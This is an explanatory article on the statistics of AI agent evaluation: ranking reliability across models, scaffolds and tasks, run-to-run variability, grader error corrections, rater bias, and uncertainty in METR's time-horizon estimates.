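| Models | 36 |
| Scaffolds | 20 |
| Model–scaffold interaction | 24 |
| Tasks | 700 |
| Task–model interaction | 300 |
| Task–scaffold interaction | 120 |
| Everything else, including randomness between runs | 900 |

The total is 2,100, which is the variance p(1 − p) of a pass-or-fail score with a 70% success rate, converted to percentage points. If every model attempts the same t tasks with the same s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking of models is

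reliability = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(task–model)/t + σ²(model–scaffold)/s + σ²(rest)/(t × s)).

The variances for tasks, scaffolds and the task–scaffold interaction drop out because they raise or lower every model's score equally. With 200 tasks and two scaffolds, the error is 300/200 + 24/2 + 900/400 = 15.75, and the reliability is 36/51.75, or 0.70. Other designs give:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
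|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 0.72 |
| 2 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.75 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.81 |

With two scaffolds, adding tasks cannot raise the reliability above 0.75, because the 12 points of model–scaffold error remain. Spreading the original 400 runs over four scaffolds raises it slightly above 0.75.

The same variances also show how uncertain the company's own forecast is. If the agent ships with the scaffold used in the test, the error variance is (700 + 300 + 120 + 900)/200 = 10.1, which gives the same standard error as before, 3.2 points. If the company replaces the scaffold with another of the same general kind, there are two more sources of error, because either scaffold may suit the agent unusually well or badly. Each scaffold adds 20 + 24 = 44 to the variance, which brings the total to 98.1 and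 the standard error to 9.9 points. The forecast for the new version then ranges from 51% to 89%. Even with unlimited test tasks, it would range from 52% to 88%.

### What agent leaderboards can rank

Those variances are invented. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated real ones from 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University, and covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (One model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) Because every run ended in success or failure, they modelled the chance of success P:

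log(P/(1 − P)) = baseline + task + model + scaffold + task–model + task–scaffold + model–scaffold.

Each term after the baseline is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the analysis estimates the width of each curve. On this scale the variance of "everything else" is fixed at π²/3, about 3.3. The formula above then gives the reliability.

They also calculated the reliability of rankings of complete systems, each a model paired with a scaffold. Differences between scaffolds then count as real differences between systems, and only the variances involving tasks count as error. With the invented variances, that reliability would be 80/(80 + 1,320/200), or 0.92.

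On the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Four of the benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
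| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last column shows that adding tasks would help little. The largest gain on any of the nine was about 0.10, on τ-bench Airline, which has only 50 tasks. A buyer choosing between finished products can therefore rely on these rankings fairly well, as long as the product uses the scaffold from the test, but they are often unreliable as rankings of the underlying models.

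Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. This "inter-scaffold reliability" ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Changing the scaffold often changed which tasks a system solved without improving its total, which is a problem for a company whose customers care about particular kinds of request.

The company needs a success rate as well as a ranking. For success rates, Hardy and colleagues calculated *absolute reliability*, which also treats anything that shifts all the scores together, such as an easy set of tasks, as error. It was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several, and they conclude that the leaderboard's data can't support reliable absolute scores. A threshold such as "at least 70%" would therefore separate these models poorly. The interval for any one agent isn't necessarily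 wide, however, because absolute reliability is a ratio and is low whenever the models are similar.

Adding different benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of the model ranking rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, because models' advantages on particular benchmarks partly cancel out. Running the full set cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, or 83% less, with a projected reliability of 0.71. The pooled estimates had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for simple average scores, but each of those comparisons had only 6 to 20 models and none was conclusive by itself. Pooling helps support claims about agents' work in general, but a company that only handles customer service would gain little from adding programming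 contests.

The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of scaffolds. Each benchmark had two or three, typically a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. As a result, the 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web is wide, from 0.004 to 0.58. The results also apply only to the models compared, many of which were close in ability, like those on the company's shortlist.

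*Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a correlation of 0.974 between estimates of models' abilities from a single scaffold and estimates that used all scaffolds and separated out their effects. But the single-scaffold results were part of the full data, and the average model had only about three scaffolds. The paper suggests that this may explain the very high correlation, so the correlation isn't strong evidence that scaffolds hardly matter.

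*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. Randomness in a single run could produce a difference of about two tasks, so part of that gap may be chance.

Rankings of how safely models behave may be even less stable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to a few models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, so a model could look relatively safe on one benchmark and relatively unsafe on another. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected reliability was only 0.51. This estimate is rough because there were so few models, and the intervals all included zero in the paper's checks with other data and methods. Still, a good rank on a general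 safety benchmark would be weak evidence that the company's agent won't invent a returns policy.

### Rewording the instructions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" as engineers do, to mean dependable behaviour rather than the variance ratio. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on the airline part of τ-bench. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

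One study measured sensitivity to wording by having a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. It divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the rate on the original wording and capped the result at 1. Models differed considerably, and many were sensitive to superficial changes. Most coped well with deliberately broken tools, so a failed database call did less damage than a rephrased request. The ratio may understate the problem, because it stays at 1 if rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it previously solved and solve ten others it previously failed.

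A decision study can treat wording as another facet. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects the error for any number of tasks, wordings and repeated runs, and recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment. The company could try 40 tasks, one from each family, with four versions of the instructions and two scaffolds. If the scores hardly changed between versions of the instructions, it could spend the rest of its budget on new task families. (Graders are a facet too, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) warns that more tasks can't remove the error they cause.)

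### Repeated runs

Hardy and colleagues rarely had more than one run for the same task, model and scaffold, so their "everything else" mixes the randomness of a run with other effects, which only repeated runs can separate. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may be due to chance.

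Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and that change can affect every later step because an agent builds each step on the previous ones. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their text and then often followed different strategies. Scores on individual tasks can vary greatly between runs. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, the same model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

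An average over runs doesn't show whether an agent solves 70% of tasks every time or solves every task 70% of the time. Two measures help to distinguish these cases. If x is the agent's long-run success rate on a task, then

chance that all k attempts succeed = average of xᵏ,

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = average of 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ,

where the averages are over tasks. Researchers write these as pass^k and pass@k. The earlier example assumed that x has a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.14 across tasks. The average of x² is therefore 0.70² + 0.14 = 0.63, so the agent would succeed on both of two attempts at 63% of tasks. It would succeed at least once on 1 − (0.30² + 0.14), or 77%.

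In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, those two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. If the agent had no randomness, both would have been 34.4%. The observed figures fall between these extremes because the agent solved some tasks reliably and others only on some runs.

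Success on any attempt is the right measure when something, such as a programmer's automated tests, can easily check the results. A customer usually gets one attempt, so 70% remains the company's forecast for the share of requests solved. The all-attempts figure matters if the company promises to treat identical requests identically. For misbehaviour, the any-attempt formula gives the chance of at least one failure in k conversations, which matters because a single invented returns policy may be enough to cause a dispute.

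Suppose the agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs. Cubing 0.6 gives a 22% chance of three successes in a row, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of three runs that contain only successes, which is 20 out of 120, or 17%. Estimating the chance of k successes in a row this way requires at least k runs.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, avoid that requirement by estimating how success rates vary across the whole set of tasks. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, or a mixture of up to four of them. A single beta distribution with the agent's mean and variance has parameters 0.35 and 0.15, and the chance of five successes in a row is

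(0.35/0.5) × (1.35/1.5) × (2.35/2.5) × (3.35/3.5) × (4.35/4.5) ≈ 55%.

The test of the method covered 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per task, and used only five of those runs to estimate results for 60 attempts. Using the observed success rates directly gave average errors of 13 to 15 points. The fitted curves reduced the errors to 5 to 7 points on mathematics competitions and to 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions. With only 30 questions, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Direct counting was more accurate whenever there were enough runs. All the benchmarks were question-and-answer tests, so the method's accuracy for agents with tools is less certain.

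The same approach works for prompt wording if each version of the prompt is treated as a task. With 300 answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, the estimated distribution of scores across prompts was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for an earlier method that used the same data.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of outcomes by running each task five times, calculating the success rate p̂ and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, while a task it solves four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall score that also covered robustness and how well agents predicted their own failures improved only slightly over two years of releases, much less than accuracy did. It improved moderately on τ-bench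 and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, prefer the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. For the company's agent, it would be 0.14/0.21, or 0.67. On the hardest level of GAIA, with 64 runs per question, the intraclass correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which answered 6.6% correctly, and 0.63 for GPT-5, which answered 44.2% correctly.

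The recommendation to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation improves too goes too far. The correlation depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the agent, just as reliability depends on how much the models differ. An agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half has an intraclass correlation of 1. Almost any customer would be better off with an agent that has a 95% chance of solving every task, even though its correlation is zero.

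## Errors made by graders

Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary, but not whether the grader's verdicts are right. A grader can miss a real case or wrongly flag a non-case. In medicine, a test's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it correctly clears.

Suppose that a "case" is a solved request, and that the company's grader recognises 98% of solved requests and 85% of failed ones. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the grader will on average report

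observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

If an agent really solves 64% of requests, the lenient grader from the earlier example passes about 68%, which adds 4 points to the agent's score. That total is made up of 62.7% passed correctly and 5.4% passed by mistake. The same grader would add 10 points for an agent that solves 30% of requests and take off a fraction of a point for one that solves 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect graders generally overstate the scores of weak systems and can understate those of strong ones. The measured difference between any two systems is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (*Youden's J*), which is 0.83 here.

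### When the misbehaviour is rare

Suppose the agent invents a returns policy in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader detects these conversations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In 100,000 conversations, the agent invents 100 policies and the grader flags 90 of them. The grader also flags 0.5% of the other 99,900 conversations, which adds about 500 false alarms. The observed rate is therefore 0.59%, almost six times the true rate.

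Pinterest uses a language model to label content when it estimates how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, since a grader that misses 10% of them lowers it by about a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

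If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895/0.895, or 0.1%.

The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on the specificity. If the company believed it was 99.6%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, and at 99.4% it would fall just below zero. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

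[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate in n machine-graded conversations, q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ real cases, and q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ clean ones. Suppose people have checked the grader on 2,000 clean conversations and 100 invented policies. The standard error is then 0.18 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.45%. Uncertainty about the specificity causes 98% of the variance, and grading another million conversations would barely narrow the interval.

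A remedy that takes less work is for people to read the 590 or so flagged conversations. They would find about 90 real cases, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives 100 per 100,000, or 0.1%. The interval shrinks to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%, provided the readers are right and the grader misses real cases no more often than it did among the 100 known ones. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, it similarly sends the detections that affect the figure most to policy experts. Otherwise it reports uncorrected rates until false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate, compared with 85% in the company's case.

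### Correcting many machine grades with a few human labels

For ordinary success rates, a small human-labelled sample can correct a large machine-graded one without anyone estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the grader scores 10,000 conversations from a trial. Staff label another 200, drawn at random from the same trial, and the grader scores those too. *Prediction-powered inference* subtracts the grader's average error on the small sample from its result on the large one:

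estimate = grader's rate on the 10,000 − average of (grader's verdict − human verdict) on the 200.

If the grader reports 68.1% on the large sample and is 4.1 points too generous on the small one, the estimate is 64%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that amounts to

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m,

where p is the grader's rate, d is the share of conversations on which grader and staff disagree, b is the grader's average error, and n and m are the sizes of the large and small samples. With d at 6.7%, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 human labels alone. The company would need about 660 human labels to do as well without the grader. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size and uses it to measure how much human work a grader saves.

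A tuned version of the method gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are less informative, so with large samples it is never less precise than human labels alone. This matters when misbehaviour is rare. If staff labelled 2,100 random conversations to find invented policies, their labels alone would give a standard error of 0.07 points. Adding the grader in the simple way would raise it to 0.16, because the false alarms add more noise than information. The tuned version would lower it only to 0.06, and reading the flagged conversations is still much better.

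Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which would have a standard error of 2.1 points in the 10,000-conversation example. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different success rate from the large one, as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference is biased when the success rates differ, as they might if staff labelled last year's conversations.

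A grader's error rates often differ between the models it marks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two graders mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology questions, one grader had a Youden's J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, which is barely better than guessing. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the worse model appear better, with an interval that excluded a tie. On maths questions, the error rates for the two models were closer and the corrections worked better.

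The company could make this mistake with a new version of its agent. Suppose the new version also solves 64% of requests but explains its failures more persuasively, so the grader accepts 25% of those failures instead of 15%. If the company corrected the new version's score with the old error rates, it would get 68% and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved by 4 points. To rule this out, the company has to label some of the new version's conversations, which uses up part of the saving.

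Even then, the corrected interval can be wide. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests whether models with access to tools carry out harmful requests, and its grader labelled 94.8% of the relevant responses harmful. One person relabelled 83 of them and agreed with the grader on 89%. After weighting those labels to match all 16,822 responses, the estimate fell to 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%, because a few disagreements in the common categories counted heavily. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the Rogan–Gladen correction and resamples the human labels along with the tasks, so its intervals include the uncertainty in the correction.

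Using a model grader is sometimes no better than relying on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the same human labels. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, one of the cheaper graders was accurate enough. Choosing which items people check can also reduce the number of human labels needed. In a test on news headlines, the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed 616 human labels to reach a given interval width, while the best competing method needed 742.

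### Consistency and correctness

Human labels are expensive, but checking a grader only against itself doesn't show whether its grades are right. A grader that marks every answer correct, for example, is perfectly consistent. Software can also make a grader look more consistent than it is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* had graders repeat their judgments, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored copies of the earlier replies.

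Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, keep the two properties apart. They gave seven model graders an original grading prompt and three trivially altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Then they fitted the standard curve from test theory to each grader's ratings, with the quality of an answer in place of a system's ability:

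P(rating of at least k) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))).

Here β_k is the quality at which a rating of k or more becomes more likely than not. Each version of the prompt has its own steepness α and thresholds β, but an answer's quality θ is the same across versions. A grader passes the first stage if the spread of quality within each rating hardly changes between prompts, and if at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences between answers. A grader that is systematically too lenient can still meet both conditions. Choi and colleagues compare a grader's quality estimates with those from human ratings only after it passes this stage.

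Like any reliability figure, the 70% depends on how much the answers differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short science answers, each with a ten-line checklist, so that the correct verdict on every line was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and 180 of the results were usable. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A flawless grader would therefore have received almost the same low coefficient, so 0.52 can't be read as the grader's reliability. In simulations with the grader's error rate held fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were.

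The grader was lenient: it marked 10.4% of the points missing from an answer as present, but only 0.1% of those present as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite. Finding these patterns requires correct labels.

Using several graders addresses a different problem, which is that the ranking of systems depends on the grader, much as it depends on the scaffold. *Ask Which, Not How Good* analysed 350,000 judgments and found that this dependence limits how reliable a ranking from one grader can be. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reliability was at most 0.60 for a single grader from a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one, and at most 0.80 for one of the six current graders. The smallest difference that a single grader could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point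 scale, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements collected from published papers was 0.28.

The limit rose to 0.99 when graders chose between two answers instead of rating each one. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to run both orders. Paired comparisons could help the company choose between two versions of its agent, but they don't produce a success rate to forecast from. A panel of graders can also agree closely because they all make the same mistake.

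### How far human experts agree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people misjudge cases too. Forensic psychologists have measured how much, because courts rely on their ratings to decide whom to detain. On one common scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, an assessor uses records and an interview to rate an offender from 0 to 2 on each of 20 traits. The test manual reports high agreement between raters, mostly from research settings.

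Agreement between graders is often lower in practice. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, 2012) compared professionals' ratings of the same offenders in real cases. The intraclass correlation, calculated across offenders rather than tasks, was 0.60 for the Psychopathy Checklist, and 0.74 and 0.78 for two scales that rely more on facts such as past convictions. All three figures were lower than those in the test manuals.

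*Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Ismail and Looman, 2016), a Canadian study, found much better agreement. It compared two routine assessments of each of 178 sex offenders, made independently by staff at different prisons. The correlation between the two scores was 0.90, slightly above the manual's figure. The assessors were all trained, usually consulted a colleague, and worked for the prison service rather than for one side in a trial. Among the 96 offenders with high scores, the correlation was only 0.63, partly because their scores were more alike.

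Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, combined 15 field studies and found an average agreement between graders of 0.70, with 0.83 in Canada and 0.65 in the United States. The American studies all came from proceedings to detain sex offenders after their sentences, where the two sides often hire their own experts. They attribute poor agreement to training, uneven case files and partisanship rather than to the scale. Robert Hare, a co-author, created the checklist and earns royalties from it.

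The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real cases can't show whether being hired changes an expert's judgment, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this experimentally in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert met for 15 minutes with someone posing as a lawyer for that side.

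Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On the Psychopathy Checklist the average gap was about three points out of 40, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. If a case had one expert from each side, the prosecution's expert would have scored the offender more than six points higher nearly a third of the time. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, a more factual scale.

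### Developers grading their own models

AI developers often grade their own models and have a stake in the results. The closest parallel in forensic work is a designer who tests their own risk scale. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, reviewed 83 studies of how well such scales predict offending. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a high-risk rating among people who later offended with the odds among those who didn't, was 6.2 in studies by a scale's designers and 3.1 in independent ones. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, who may also have used their scales more carefully than other people do. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest.

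This evidence is a good reason to use outside graders, especially where grading takes judgment. A reviewer's loyalties can sway a decision about whether the agent "misled" a customer more than one about whether it sent a refund to the right account. Biased grading also affects the statistical corrections. If a developer's staff supply the human labels and favour their own product, the corrected score will reproduce their bias with a narrow interval around it.

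The study by Murrie and colleagues doesn't show that developers' published scores are inflated, or by how much. It looked at individual experts who had a client in a legal dispute, whereas a developer's safety reviewers may see their job as finding faults. It also provides little evidence about model graders, which have no employer. Their known bias is a preference for their own output, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, and hiding the models' names made little difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark, while the Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low on instructions that are easy to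 verify. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of models favouring their own family.

The company can measure its own reviewers' bias by copying the forensic experiment. It could give two groups of reviewers the same transcripts and tell one group that a competitor built the agent. If that group finds more invented policies, the difference is an estimate of how much the reviewers' loyalty shifts the score.

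## Uncertainty in a fitted capability measure: METR's time horizons

The company's 70% comes from counting solved requests, perhaps with a correction for grading errors. For some of the best-known figures for AI capability, analysts instead fit a curve to the test results and read the figure off the curve, so a different curve would give a different figure from the same results. The best-documented example is the *time horizon*, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for models going back to 2019, and many forecasts of AI progress start from these estimates.

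### From task results to a horizon

METR's test has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR times people with relevant skills and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model usually attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.

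The *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits the standard curve from test theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Solving for the length at which the chance is p gives

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

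so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.5 it is only a sixteenth.

Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a very gentle slope, with a β of about 0.6.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. Some tasks are closely related, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by 1 over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

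### The bootstrap interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which extends the cluster bootstrap to three levels. In each repetition, the program redraws the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Reproducing all of METR's results takes roughly 300,000 fits, most of them for these intervals.

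The intervals around METR's time horizons are wide. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a METR note from January 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

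Earlier models' intervals typically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. Intervals are wider for stronger models because the test has too few long tasks. When the fitted curve slopes as gently as it does for Opus 4.6, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model's chance of success on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the curve would cross 50% at about 24 hours. But the test has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and a success rate of 50% on 31 unrelated tasks has a standard error of 9 percentage points. This is only a rough guide because the fit also uses results on shorter tasks, but chance results on a few tasks could double the estimate. The upper limit is poorly constrained because the test has no tasks over 30 hours.

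The test that produced the Opus 4.5 interval had 14 long tasks among its 170, compared with 31 in the larger set. When METR (2026) moved to the larger set in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 came down.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's own interval, for the same reason that pairing helped the company compare two versions of its agent. A draw with many easy tasks raises both horizons, so part of the error cancels in their ratio. Suppose each model's interval spans a factor of two in both directions. If their errors were unrelated, the interval for the ratio would span a factor of 2.7 in both directions. With a correlation of 0.8, it would span a factor of 1.55. METR's published intervals don't reflect this gain, because the bootstrap treats each model separately. Even with the gain, a lead of 10% or 20% means very little, and METR advises readers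 not to care about it.

### The choice of curve

The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on different draws of tasks, so it can't reveal a mistake in the analysis itself. METR found such a mistake in early 2026 and described it that March in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by Alexander Barry. The fit had penalized steep curves, a common technique called *regularization*, without good justification. Most of a strong model's results come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

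Even without the penalty, the curve may be too flat. The logistic curve gives failure on very easy tasks a probability near zero, but AI models do occasionally fail them, and these failures weigh heavily in the fit. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(0.001) = 6.9, ten times as much as a failure it gave a 50% chance. The fit reduces this loss by flattening the whole curve.

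Barry showed that improving a model's results can lower its 50% horizon. When he changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell because the fitted curve no longer had to account for failures on short tasks, so it could drop more steeply at the long end.

He then tried about a dozen other methods, including curves with a small fixed chance of failure on any task, curves that approach certainty more slowly, and simple rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, but several other methods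 did almost as well, so the data don't show which curve is right.

Barry also refitted the curves without the 15% of tasks that are public, in case AI models had seen them in training. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of work. If so, the drop mostly shows again how much the estimate depends on a few tasks, and the bootstrap interval already covers that uncertainty.

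### Noise in the human times

The bootstrap also treats every task's length as exactly known, although METR estimates it from a few people's timings or from one researcher's judgement. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same task and calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is about 4.

Noise in the recorded task times can bias time horizons. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there partly because a worker was slow or an estimate was too high. An AI model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved a 10-hour one, so the noise tends to push a strong model's 50% horizon up. At the short end, some "10-minute" tasks actually take an hour, and failures on them push the 80% horizon down.

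The noise in the data can't be removed, so a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate", adds more noise and uses the effect on the result to estimate what the result would be without any. The first step is to measure how noisy the times already are. Barry modelled the errors as multiplicative, with a standard deviation on the natural-log scale of 0.78/√n for a task with n successful timings and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate.

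Next he added random noise with λ times the existing variance, which brings the total to 1 + λ times the original. For each value of λ he created 200 noisier data sets and refitted the horizons. He then fitted a curve to the results:

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = exp(bλ).

The last step is to set λ to −1, where the total noise variance is zero, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon × exp(−b). For Opus 4.6 this was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original figure. This implies b = 0.45, meaning that doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by about 57% on average.

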